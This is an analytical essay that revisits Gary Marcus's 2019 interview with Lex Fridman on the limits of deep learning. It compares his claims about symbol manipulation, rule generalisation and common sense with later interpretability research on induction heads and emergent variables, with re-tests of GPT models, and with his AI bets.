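# Gary Marcus's 2019 interview with Lex Fridman on the limits of deep learning, compared with later AI

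## The October 2019 interview and what Marcus claimed

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of deep learning, the method behind most current artificial intelligence. On 3 October 2019, Lex Fridman published an 85-minute interview with him, recorded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode, *Gary Marcus*, is subtitled "Toward a Hybrid of Deep Learning and Symbolic AI", which fairly describes what Marcus wanted. He described what AI systems could not do at the time, gave reasons that he thought were more fundamental than the state of the engineering, named a test that would impress him, and made a few forecasts. Seven years later, much of this can be checked.

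Marcus had studied under the psychologist Steven Pinker and built his career around the question of why children could learn language when machines couldn't. By 2019 he was a professor emeritus at New York University. He had founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine learning company that Uber bought in 2016, and more recently Robust.AI, with the roboticist Rodney Brooks. He had just published *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and much of the conversation follows that book.

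### How the systems of 2019 learned

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, enter at the input units, pass through one or more hidden layers, and come out at units that stand for the possible answers. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network on handwritten digits, engineers show it an image of a 2, compare its output with the label "2", and change the weights to reduce the error a little. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. If E is the error and w a weight, the new weight is w − η·∂E/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Deep learning means doing this repeatedly in a network with many layers, and "deep" refers only to the number of layers.

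*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) reports that the network that made deep learning famous in 2012 had 60 million adjustable parameters and learned from roughly a million labelled pictures in about a thousand categories. Classifiers like this were still the standard case when Marcus talked to Fridman. They learned from millions of examples, each with a label such as "Eiffel Tower" or "cat". The most celebrated system was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a classical search through possible moves. Google had demonstrated an assistant that sounded human on the phone, but Marcus pointed out that when it was announced, it worked only for hairdressers, restaurants and opening hours.

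The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-2. A large language model (LLM) is a big neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next piece of text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to write labels. Robert Wright, in a book excerpt that Fortune (2026) published, stresses that people never give the model anything like a dictionary, yet by the end of training it has developed its own way of representing what words mean. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, argued in a 2018 lecture that systems work much better when people build in no linguistic knowledge at all, while Marcus believed nearly the opposite. GPT-2 was also a transformer, a design in which each position in a text can draw information from other positions, and most LLMs since then have shared that basic design.

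Marcus argued that all these systems lacked symbol manipulation, which is computing with explicit symbols and rules, as ordinary programs and formal logic do. The equation f = ma gives the right force for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried. He calls such a rule an operation over variables. A person who is told the rule is "add two" and shown a couple of cases can do it for a million. Rules of the form "if x is greater than y, do this" work the same way, and programmers use them to write phone operating systems and web browsers. Marcus said no rational person would try to make a browser by training a network on logs of keystrokes and screenshots. A hybrid, or neurosymbolic, system combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. In his example, a neural network recognises a bottle and something closer to rules is used to work out what a bottle does.

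### The ten challenges of 2018

The 2018 paper is the nearest thing to a written version of the case he made on air. Fridman read out its list of challenges at 28:25, in shortened form. In full, the complaints against deep learning are these:

1. It is hungry for data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 can use the word at once, while networks work best with thousands, millions or billions of examples.
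2. It learns shallowly and transfers poorly to tasks that differ a little from the training.
3. It has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure, such as a clause inside a clause.
4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer depends on things the text leaves unsaid.
5. It is not transparent. Engineers can locate a unit in the network but often cannot say what it stands for.
6. It makes poor use of prior knowledge. One network learned to judge whether towers of blocks would fall without anybody giving it Newton's laws.
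7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation. Children's height and vocabulary rise together, but growing taller doesn't teach anyone words.
8. It presumes a largely stable world, which suits Go better than economics.
9. It approximates well, but people cannot fully trust its answers. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang slipped distracting sentences into reading passages, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.
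10. It is hard to engineer with, because nobody can guarantee that a part which works today will work on unfamiliar data.

Nine of the paper's ten headings contain the words "thus far", so they read as criticisms of the state of the art. But Marcus also traced many of the problems to a common cause. He argued that networks do well on new cases that lie among their training examples but break down on cases outside them, and that deep learning had as yet no general solution to this. He concluded that the field should keep deep learning as one tool among many rather than abandon it.

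When Fridman asked which of the ten mattered most, Marcus admitted to being evasive and said they go together. He thought a solution would start with a machine that has a model of how things work. A system may pick up that bottles and bottle caps tend to occur together, but it has no model of how the thread on the cap fits the thread on the bottle so that tightening the cap keeps the water in.

### The claims, in four kinds

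In the interview, Marcus moves quickly between claims about existing machines and claims about what such machines could ever do, sometimes within a sentence. The table sorts the main claims.

| Kind of claim | Time | What Marcus said |
|---|---|---|
| Description of 2019 systems | 3:41 | In understanding language, machines are "far behind my five-year-old" |
| | 4:09 | Machines lack common sense, such as that people drink water to quench thirst |
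| | 13:09 | Reading is "completely outside the current technology" |
| | 27:01 | No system can play Go and then switch to a rectangular board without retraining |
| | 54:45 | Large amounts of data have brought no material progress in understanding natural language |
| Limit of principle | 32:59 | "I'm a skeptic that that kind of emergence per se can work", on abstractions arising in a very large network |
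| | 42:10 | Networks learn correlations between inputs and outputs and not operations over variables |
| | 1:16:19 | Layered architectures without built-in knowledge will not solve these problems |
| | 1:18:38 | A system that deals only in correlations cannot be aligned with human values |
| Test | 1:08:24 | A comprehension challenge: watch a film or read a story, then answer open-ended questions about why characters act as they do |
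| Forecast | 2:14 | Progress is linear where the futurist Ray Kurzweil sees an exponential, and in some areas close to zero |
| | 19:50 | General intelligence will come, and 500 years is probably plenty |
| | 1:13:11 | Researchers will build hybrids and relabel them as deep learning |
| | 1:13:54 | He doesn't "stay up at night worrying" that a single neural network will manage the comprehension he described |

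Marcus, known to some mainly as a naysayer, conceded a lot on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He saw no argument in principle against machine intelligence and thought little of people who believe there is some magic inside the brain. He said humans are a low bar that machines will eventually far exceed. Machines already beat most people at calculation and games. For recognising things in pictures, he called deep learning the best method anyone had devised for learning from labelled examples.

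Marcus wanted AI to have both rules and learning, while much of the work of 2019 had only learning. He was not asking for a return to the expert systems of the 1980s, which did almost no learning. Programmers built those systems by interviewing an expert, such as a doctor, and turning the answers into hundreds of rules by hand. He told Fridman that the chapter on common sense in *Rebooting AI* opens with an attack on his own "home team", the believers in symbols and logic, whose methods he thought covered only a small part of the problem.

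Marcus's most consequential concession came at 42:23, right after he said that networks learn only correlations. He added that someday people may build "a new form of deep learning" that incorporates operations over variables, and that it would help a lot. He mentioned early work on differentiable programming, which makes program-like steps trainable by backpropagation. So the limit he had in mind applied to what he called the classic stuff, such as the image classifiers, and not to everything that might one day be called deep learning.

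I think that excuses him less than it might seem, because later in the interview he applied the same argument to GPT-2 by name. He said that neither the fundamental architecture nor the fundamental limit had changed in two decades. If a larger transformer, trained in broadly the same way, reliably applies a rule to cases unlike its training data, that is evidence against him, and he can't reasonably call the transformer a new form of deep learning after the fact. But if the model succeeds by writing a program and running it, symbol manipulation contributed to the result, and Marcus can reasonably say that this is the hybrid he asked for.

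Marcus's descriptions of AI have to be judged against the systems of 2019, because a model that reads well in 2026 is not evidence that GPT-2 could. Even by that standard, some of them look too sweeping. He told Fridman that there had been no actual progress on language understanding, but he had acknowledged in a 2018 paper that machines were having some success at finding answers stated explicitly in a passage.

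The difficulty of the comprehension challenge lies in its conditions. Marcus wanted a system to answer questions about unfamiliar films from a large set, at human level or better, and the questions could not be multiple choice. He ruled out a machine built for one film, though he would have been reasonably impressed by one that could handle all Westerns. A system might do well on a similar test and still leave room for argument about whether it had met his conditions.

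The forecasts are also hard to assess because almost none includes a date or a unit. It is unclear what "linear" refers to, and benchmark scores, the length of the tasks a machine can finish and the money people pay for it can all rise at different rates over the same years. Nobody can check the 500-year figure. The remark about not losing sleep is easier to grade. Fridman had asked whether deep learning might achieve this comprehension as early as the following year, and Marcus clearly thought it unlikely that a single network would do it.

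### Two reviews from 2026

In March 2026, David Goldblatt, posting as davegoldblatt, published *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*. He used language models to extract 2,218 testable claims from the 474 newsletter posts Marcus had published since May 2022, and to score them against the evidence as of 2 March. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims were the most accurate. No human checked the verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, Goldblatt said the main weakness was that a language model was judging claims about language models.

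Such a count also gives safe and daring claims equal weight. A commenter in that discussion complained that Marcus mixes indisputable points, such as that LLMs make mistakes, with grand predictions that nobody can falsify. Whether or not the complaint is fair to the newsletter, it is a good reason not to reduce the 2019 interview to a percentage. Goldblatt's collection starts in 2022, so it excludes the interview.

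Benjamin Todd's 2026 review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers forecasts from many people over the 18 months to October 2026. Todd found that superforecasters, the public, AI researchers and he himself had all expected slower progress than occurred. The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem of the rank of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, in July 2025. The review mentions Marcus only once, for calling Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

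## Applying a learned rule outside the training data

Marcus's claim that networks learn only correlations goes back to experiments he published in 1998. He spent about two minutes on them on the Lex Fridman Podcast, starting at 40:10. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) presents them in full and argues against psychologists who hoped that networks of simple units would make rules and variables unnecessary in theories of the mind. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the networks' failure, so readers can tell where the argument applies.

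### A network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus trained neural networks to copy a number. He wrote each number in binary and gave the network ten input units and ten output units, one of each per digit, with ten hidden units in between. The number 24 is 16 + 8, or 11000 without the leading zeros, and the correct output is also 11000. A network trained on all 1,024 possible inputs learned to copy them, but one trained only on the even numbers failed on the odd ones. Given 25, which is 11001, such a network puts out 11000, or 24. Marcus tried more hidden units, more layers, other learning rates and other orderings of the examples, but none of these changes helped.

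The reason lies in how backpropagation changes the weights. For a weight w that leads from a hidden unit to an output unit, the change after each example is

Δw = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · h

where η is the learning rate, h is the activity of the hidden unit, o is the output the network produced (always between 0 and 1) and t is the target. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so for the last output t is always 0. That makes t − o negative while the other factors are positive, and the weight goes down. With η = 0.1, o = 0.5 and h = 0.8, the change is 0.1 × (−0.5) × 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.01. By the time o has fallen to 0.1, the change has shrunk to about −0.0007. It never turns positive, so training pushes the last output towards 0 whatever the input.

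The weights leading out of an input unit also change in proportion to that unit's activity. The last input was 0 for every even number, so its outgoing weights kept their random starting values. When 25 sets that input to 1 for the first time, it sends an arbitrary signal into the hidden layer.

Learning to copy nine digits correctly doesn't teach the network to copy the tenth, because the error for the last output depends only on that unit's own target and output. Errors on the other digits do change the hidden layer, which all ten outputs use, but the weights from that layer to the last output change only in response to the last output's own errors. Marcus called this output independence, and in effect it means that the network learns each digit as a separate problem instead of learning to copy in general.

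Marcus was careful not to call the network's answer wrong. The rule "copy x if it is even, otherwise give x − 1" fits the training data just as well as "copy x". People simply prefer "copy x", and adults chose it consistently in his informal tests.

The paper defines a "training space." A new input lies inside that space if each of its feature values occurred somewhere in training, even if the combination is new. After training on 101 and 011, the input 111 is inside, because every position has been 1 at least once. If the training numbers are all even, an odd number is outside. More data of the same kind doesn't help. A network of this sort could learn "an X is an X" for 999 words and still fail on the thousandth. Training on a different task doesn't help either. Marcus first taught a network to copy all the numbers, odd ones included, and then taught it to reverse the digits of even numbers,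 but it still could not reverse odd ones.

### From "blicket" to "dax"

Marcus also ran the test with words. He trained a network to read one word at a time and predict the next, using sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". The network had one unit for each word. When he gave it "a blicket is a", it activated "rose" or "tulip" in some runs and no word strongly in others. It never activated "blicket".

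Marcus told Fridman (1:13:59) that twenty-one years later a DeepMind researcher thought he had proved Marcus wrong by getting GPT-2 to complete "a rose is a rose, a tulip is a tulip, a lily is a" correctly. Marcus found this a little impressive and asked whether it worked in general, and with invented words such as "dax". About twenty minutes later, the researcher replied that GPT-2 had some problems with those. In the interview, Marcus concluded that his old predictions still held.

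This is weak evidence because Marcus did not say how many words the researcher tried or how often GPT-2 failed. "Some problems" also doesn't quite match the 1998 argument, which predicts that the model should fail on a new word every time if the word is like the last binary digit.

### How a transformer copies a word it has never seen

GPT-2 could sometimes succeed because a transformer copies differently from Marcus's networks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described the basic mechanism. An attention head is the part of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to another, and an induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the same text. After "a dax is a", for example, an induction head can predict "dax" because "dax" followed the earlier "a".

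1. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A rare word like "dax" might become "d" and "ax". Both pieces were common in training, so neither is in the position of Marcus's last digit.
2. One attention head copies into each position a trace of the token before it. The position of "d" now carries the information that "a" came just before.
3. At the final "a", the induction head computes a vector q and compares it with a vector k at every earlier position. The product q·k is large where the trace matches "a", so most of the head's attention goes to "d".
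4. The head sends the content of that position through its output weights, which raises the score of "d" as the next token.
5. Once "d" is in place, the same two heads find what followed "d" the first time and raise the score of "ax".

The weights in steps 3 and 4 are the same for every token. If a mistake in copying "rose" changes them during training, it also changes how the model copies "dax", so the output independence that Marcus's derivation relies on does not hold. Olsson and colleagues point out that the rule applies to any two tokens. The model also needs no retraining to use a new pairing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) describes how transformers pick up new associations from the input alone.

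The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads greatly reduced the ability to learn from context. For large models, the evidence that these heads account for most of that ability was largely correlational.

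Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models have attention heads that copy whole words as units of meaning, as well as heads that copy token by token. When they disabled the token-by-token heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Copying nonsense words depends on the token-by-token heads. This may be why GPT-2 did better with "lily" than with "dax", since either kind of head could copy "lily", though nobody seems to have checked this on the 2019 example.

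Simple copying still isn't enough to complete Marcus's full sentence. In "a rose is a rose, a tulip is a tulip, a dax is a", the words "is a" come before "rose" and "tulip" but never before "dax". A head that only matched the most recent words would favour "rose" or "tulip", a mistake the 1998 network sometimes made. To predict "dax", the model has to represent a variable, something like "whatever this clause began with".

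### Variables that nobody built in

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such variables inside Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their task derives from one that Marcus and colleagues used in the late 1990s to argue that seven-month-old infants learn abstract rules. Each problem gives two complete examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and an unfinished third. After "lamp fork lamp" and "river coin river", the continuation of "shoe cloud" should be "shoe". The researchers drew the words at random, so the model could not get the answer from associations between particular words. Llama answered 95% of 2,000 prompts correctly.

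They found three groups of attention heads. Heads in the early layers mark the third word of each example by its role, as a repeat of the first word or of the second, largely regardless of which word it is. Heads in the middle layers use these marks to predict which role comes next. Heads in the late layers fetch the word that has that role in the unfinished example. Programmers call this last step dereferencing, which means looking up the value that a variable currently holds.

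To test whether the heads do this, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts in which the same word ended each example but played a different role. When they moved the heads' activity from one prompt into the other, the model's output shifted towards the answer for the other rule. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling the least important heads in the same layers had no such effect until nearly all were disabled. These results are much better evidence than a high score alone, because a score doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

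Unlike an ordinary computer's copy instruction, the heads' activity keeps some trace of the particular words, so the variables aren't perfectly clean. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why models sometimes reason better about some subjects than others. The model also got one problem in twenty wrong, but that figure doesn't indicate how the far stronger models of 2026 would do.

A smaller experiment tracked how a network learned to use variables. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer of 37.8 million parameters on 450,000 short programs. A program might set k = 2, then j = k, then w = j, with irrelevant assignments mixed in, and the model had to give the value of w. In the first 800 training steps, the model learned only that the answer is a number, and was right about 12% of the time. It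 then learned the shortcut of taking a number from the first line or two, where the answer often appears, which raised accuracy to 56%. From about step 34,000, it began to follow the chain of assignments, which eventually raised accuracy above 99.9%.

Wu and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the internal trace of the original number with that of another number and observing where the replacement changed the answer. They also found that the model had kept the shortcut, built the general method on top of it, and overrode the shortcut when necessary. The test has limits that matter for Marcus's argument. The programs were new, but all 26 variable names and all ten digits had occurred in training, and no chain was longer than four steps, so the test doesn't show that the model can follow much longer chains.

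### Whether the architecture had to change

At 1:17:10 Marcus summed up his 1998 position by saying that to model how humans do this kind of thing, "you're gonna have to change the architecture". He could now reply that the transformer was the change he had asked for, and his 1998 paper gives some support for this. A critic of an early draft had proposed a network with one input unit and one output unit, which would slide along the number and copy a digit at a time. Marcus agreed that it would work for any number, but objected that it was a symbolic program in disguise, equivalent to "for each bit, copy the bit". A transformer likewise applies the same copying weights at every position in the text.

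But in the interview, Marcus had applied the old limit to GPT-2, which was already a transformer. More recent experiments also undermine the reply by showing that networks can learn such rules without a transformer's special features.

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accept Marcus's result and give their own proof of it. They trace the problem to how he represented the input. If each object or property has its own unit, a new object activates a unit whose weights were never trained. They instead represented each object by ten random numbers and trained a plain network with one hidden layer to say whether two objects were the same. The network became nearly perfect on objects that had not appeared in training, though it needed more than 1,000 examples.

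A solution exists because a hidden layer can compute the differences between the two objects' numbers (a₁ − b₁, b₁ − a₁ and so on) and set the negative ones to zero. For any a and b, the remaining values sum to zero only if the objects are identical. Every weight gets trained because practically every input number is non-zero.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns and removed features of the transformer one at a time. To test whether a network had a real variable for the rule, they shifted its internal activity from the average for one rule to the average for the other and counted how often the output switched to the other rule's answer. The output switched 100% of the time for the standard transformer and, in all five runs, for a plain layered network with no attention.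 That network took about 40,000 steps to learn the task and the transformer about 20,000, so the transformer's design made learning faster but wasn't necessary for it.

The results depended on the variety of the training data. Networks trained on 200 examples memorised the answers and had no usable variable, while the intervention always worked on those trained on 100,000. Li and Webb also ran a test that resembles one of Marcus's examples, a study in which children under two heard an invented noun only as the subject of a sentence and then used it as an object. They trained networks on tokens that appeared only in role A or only in role B, then swapped the roles. The networks failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens, but with 10,000 even the network without attention was perfect.

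Marcus had considered this solution in 1998. He objected that new items will often have features that training never covered. He added that if a network succeeded because its input was represented in the right way, the credit would belong to whatever innate machinery prepared that input. The first objection is sound, but it is much weaker when a model builds new words from familiar pieces. The second doesn't fit the later networks, because nobody chose their representations. In Li and Webb's experiments, the token vectors start out random, and backpropagation shapes them along with the rest of the network.

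The 1998 derivation is correct for networks with one unit per feature, and Marcus was right that copying an arbitrary word takes something like a variable. He was wrong that only a system "innately endowed with machinery that instantiates the machinery of symbol-manipulation" could do it. Yang and colleagues largely agree with this assessment. For the 2019 interview, his error matters more than what he got right, because his doubts about emergence in very large networks rested on it.

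### Where learned rules remain fragile

The same experiments show how a network can appear to have learned a rule when it hasn't. In one series, Li and Webb increased the share of tokens that were tied to a single role. Accuracy on ordinary test problems stayed nearly perfect, but the success rate of their intervention, which indicates whether a network is using a real variable, fell from 98% to almost zero. The networks had instead memorized which token goes with which role, and no test resembling the training data would have revealed it. Marcus had warned about this kind of failure, but he expected the solution to require a different design, whereas more varied data fixed it here.

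Building copying into a model can still help. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with an added component that explicitly copies earlier text. At 1.7 billion parameters, they repeated random sequences better than ordinary transformers. They also had only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models on sequences of 128 tokens, because the added component did most of the copying. This supports Marcus's view that designers should supply useful structure, but not his stronger claim that such structure is necessary.

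None of these studies tests a rule like "add two", Marcus's example in the interview. To add two to a long number, a model must compute a new value, sometimes carrying a digit through many places, rather than find an existing value and copy it unchanged. Success on five-token patterns is weak evidence that a model can do this.

### The Go board and the Breakout paddle

At 26:44 in the interview, Marcus said that a Go program trained on five million games on a square board would need another five million to play on a rectangular one, while any human player could adapt with little trouble. At 30:08 he said that a network that has learned the video game Breakout fails if someone moves the paddle a few pixels, because it has learned correlations between pixels and has no representation of a paddle, a ball or a wall.

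The Breakout failure is the same kind of failure as the one with odd numbers. If the paddle has never appeared in a certain row of the screen, the network has had no chance to learn what a paddle there means. Convolution partly solves this by applying the same small set of weights at every place in an image, which lets a network recognise the same shape anywhere. But the later layers, which choose the move, may still depend on where the shape usually was. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus praised convolution as a piece of built-in knowledge and said the field needed more of them.

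He also said that a network should in principle be able to learn this for itself, but that nobody had a system that did. Li and Webb's results suggest that such a system would need training on many board shapes, because five million games on one board do not require it to separate the rules of Go from the shape of the board. A program trained on many shapes from the start could then play on a new rectangle without retraining, which is all that Marcus's example strictly requires. He would not have been satisfied with that. When Fridman asked whether flexibility about board shapes was what he meant by general intelligence, Marcus called it a first step in the right direction. He meant carrying knowledge from one domain to another, as when a viewer who has seen many car chases can appreciate one in *Breaking Bad* that has only one person in it.

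## Common sense, stories and the concept of harm

The copying experiments concern rules that apply to any word, whatever it means, but Marcus also wanted machines to know about the things that words refer to. He called this kind of knowledge a cognitive model. His example at 29:35 was the bottle cap, which a system may associate with bottles without knowing how the threads make a seal. A cap whose threads have worn smooth still looks like a cap and still turns up next to bottles, so only a system with a cognitive model has a reason to expect a leak. Four months after the interview, in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus proposed building AI around such models instead of relying on ever-larger training sets.

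Getting a cognitive model into a machine is hard, even with the symbols and logic that Marcus favoured. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave an example that logic handles well. A bottle is a vessel, and a vessel must have no holes to carry its contents, so a bottle shouldn't have a hole in it. His next example was a cheese grater, which has holes on purpose. A programmer can build one in a game engine and fly a cartoon character through the holes, but no system understood why the handle is on top or how to hold the cheese. Marcus and Davis once wrote a paper of about 45 pages on what a container is, though Marcus doubted that anybody had read it. Davis needed about three months to get the logical statements right.

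Yann LeCun, the deep learning pioneer and Marcus's longtime colleague at New York University, wanted the machine to do this work itself by watching videos and learning to predict the next frame. At 36:11 Marcus replied that he had never seen a system that could watch videos and robustly predict which containers would leak. He expected somebody to try it now that he had said so. It's a good test because a leak may depend on a crack a few pixels wide, and the prediction can soon be checked. Success with written questions doesn't meet this challenge, since a language model may be trained on a great deal of text about leaky buckets and still miss the crack in the one on the screen.

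Marcus also guessed that machines might master physical reasoning long before psychological reasoning. A robot can practise putting caps on bottles, he said, but it can't pinch people to see how they respond. Fridman objected that human behaviour is easier to capture digitally than the physical world. Fridman's view looks better for language models, at least, because they could learn about people from what people write, without experimenting on them.

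### The lost wallet

Marcus's test case for reasoning about people was a scene from Laura Ingalls Wilder's children's story *Farmer Boy*. *If Computers Are So Smart, How Come They Can’t Read?*, a chapter of *Rebooting AI*, describes the scene. Nine-year-old Almanzo finds a wallet in the street and asks Mr Thompson whether he has lost one. Thompson slaps a hand to his pocket, shouts that he has lost a wallet with $1,500 in it, and counts the money twice when he gets it back.

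Two questions in the chapter are why Thompson slapped his pocket and whether he knew the wallet was gone before Almanzo spoke. Wilder doesn't say, so a reader has to work out that Thompson believed the wallet was in his pocket and that Almanzo's question made him doubt it. The reader must also know that people can feel a wallet through cloth, and that they check urgently when they might have lost something valuable.

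In November 2018, Marcus and Davis gave the scene and four easier questions to a leading question-answering model on the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence's website. It correctly answered how much money was in the wallet and who owned it. But when asked what was in the wallet, it answered "counted the money", and it named Thompson as the person who found it. A Google service that searched the sentences of 100,000 books was even more brittle. When they asked who betrayed his teacher for 30 pieces of silver, six of its twenty answers named Judas. That number fell to two when they replaced "pieces of silver" with "coins", and to zero when they replaced "betrayed" with "sold out".

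The book went to press before GPT-2 came out, so Marcus ran the wallet story through GPT-2 for an article in Wired. At 1:15:32 he told Fridman that the text it produced was perfectly fluent but "totally inconsistent with the conceptual underpinnings of the story". He didn't say what GPT-2 had written or how many times he had tried, but he invited viewers to repeat the experiment on a public website. The task also differed from the one in the book, because GPT-2 continued the story and did not have to answer the five questions. Even so, a system that contradicts a story it has just received is failing to keep track of who did what.

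### Three rounds of re-testing

In January 2020, Marcus described more failures of this kind in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in The Gradient. He typed the beginning of a passage and let GPT-2 finish it. In GPT-2's completions, two trophies on a table plus one more made five, and a person who grew up in Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on a later version of GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* counts five to seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on how strictly they are judged. The model gave the right number of trophies, three, and gave Greek as the language of a person from Mykonos. It still gave a third of a litre as the amount left in a broken bottle after all the water had come out.

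By then Marcus and Davis had published a second list, in MIT Technology Review, of problems that the original GPT-3 got wrong. In one, a person accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it, and in GPT-3's continuation the person dies. In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3's solution was to saw the door in half. Alexander gave six of these problems to the later model and awarded it 4.5 points. In its answers, the drinker survived and the table fit through the doorway once its legs were removed. The half point was for a problem in which a lawyer with stained trousers considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The model's answer was that this was not normal court attire but that the lawyer might persuade the court to accept it.

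Alexander then put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. According to a follow-up post on Astral Codex Ten, she got 73% and GPT-3 got 63%. The two rounds had fifteen prompts in total, so the scores were apparently 11 and 9.5 out of fifteen, a difference of one and a half questions. In 2019 Marcus had said machines were "far behind" his own five-year-old at understanding language. One child and fifteen questions can't establish much, but Marcus had picked the questions because machines failed them, which if anything favoured the child.

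The same selection makes the progress between models look somewhat larger than it was. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second attempt at a failed prompt can succeed by luck. Alexander does not report retrying the failed prompts on the older models.

The third round came in February 2025. Marcus had asked ChatGPT, using the free model GPT-4o, for a table of US states with their population, area and median income, and it left some states out. Benjamin Todd tried the same request on o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, and it listed all fifty. It made none of the errors Marcus had reported, though Todd thought some of the figures were probably still wrong. Todd's test differed slightly in that he asked o1 to count the vowels in the names of US states, while Marcus had asked about Canadian provinces.

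The models may have seen the answers in training, because companies train language models on web text and Marcus's lists were on the open web, often with remarks on what a sensible answer would be. Alexander tried a similar example of his own alongside each prompt to see whether OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. His extra examples also offer some protection against leaks, although he gives no separate score for them. Leaks are a much less likely explanation for the 2025 result, because Marcus's questions were only about a week old and o1 was already on sale. However, a table of states tests careful checking more than common sense.

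### Marcus's reply

Marcus accepted that newer models had a better chance of getting any given example right. But as Astral Codex Ten quotes him, he saw "no reason whatsoever" to think that the underlying problem, the lack of cognitive models, had gone away. He thought the newer models had more data on how people string words together, and so more patterns to match. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4. Alexander declined because he expected the same, but he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on such questions.

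Marcus is right that corrected answers don't prove a system has a model of the world, but errors don't prove it lacks one either. The five-year-old missed about a quarter of the questions, and nobody would conclude that she has no idea how the world works. If we treat right answers as only pattern matching and wrong answers as evidence that the model is missing, no score could count against Marcus, and the bet he offered has this weakness.

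Steven Pinker sided with Marcus. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters* he doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, and added that even if it did, this would not show that human language works the same way. The first point has held up poorly, since by Todd's account GPT-4 solved most of the problems that Marcus had set for GPT-3. The second is fair, but it concerns how people use language, while Marcus's claim was about what the machines could do.

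Testing a model on something new gives better evidence. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, and a player has to discover how each one works. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on it, and 99% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reported that Astra kept a compact symbolic description of the environment as it played. In one case it recorded which way a hub was pointing, how long each mechanism was and what each control did.

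Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily vindicating" after campaigning for symbolic world models for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust the ability is. His position has changed since 2022, as he now accepts that an OpenAI product builds world models, to some unknown extent. These are invented worlds, though, and a system could map one perfectly without knowing that people keep wallets in their pockets.

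### From *Breaking Bad* to the Brundage bet

The comprehension challenge combines both demands, because a film presents a new situation that viewers need everyday knowledge to understand. Marcus first proposed it in The New Yorker. A program would watch *Breaking Bad* and explain, for instance, why Walter White took out a hit on Jesse. The test could also use a podcast or a written story. Marcus later described it with Praveen Paritosh of Google, who was working out how to run it, in a special issue of AI Magazine that collected about fourteen proposed tests of machine intelligence.

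At 1:11:03, Marcus gave Fridman the example of the scene in *Spartacus* where one man after another stands up and says "I am Spartacus". Viewers know that at most one of them can be telling the truth, and they understand that the others are lying to protect someone and to defend what they believe in. Marcus said that if a machine could explain that, he would sit down and say that AI "has really achieved a lot".

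That scene is useless as a test of a modern language model because it is so famous that explanations of it, perhaps including Marcus's own, may well be in the model's training data. A test would have to use a new film.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten raised another difficulty, arguing that if the program may transcribe the dialogue, any leading language model should be able to answer the questions, except for films with little speech. Marcus allowed written versions, so a transcript is allowed, but it can leave out the action a question is about. One of his sample questions was why a character picked up a stone, and film dialogue rarely mentions actions like that.

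The challenge later became part of two wagers. Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet on artificial general intelligence, which required a system to pass at least three of five tests. The first test was to watch films and accurately describe what was going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.

Marcus made the second wager, which is still open, on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

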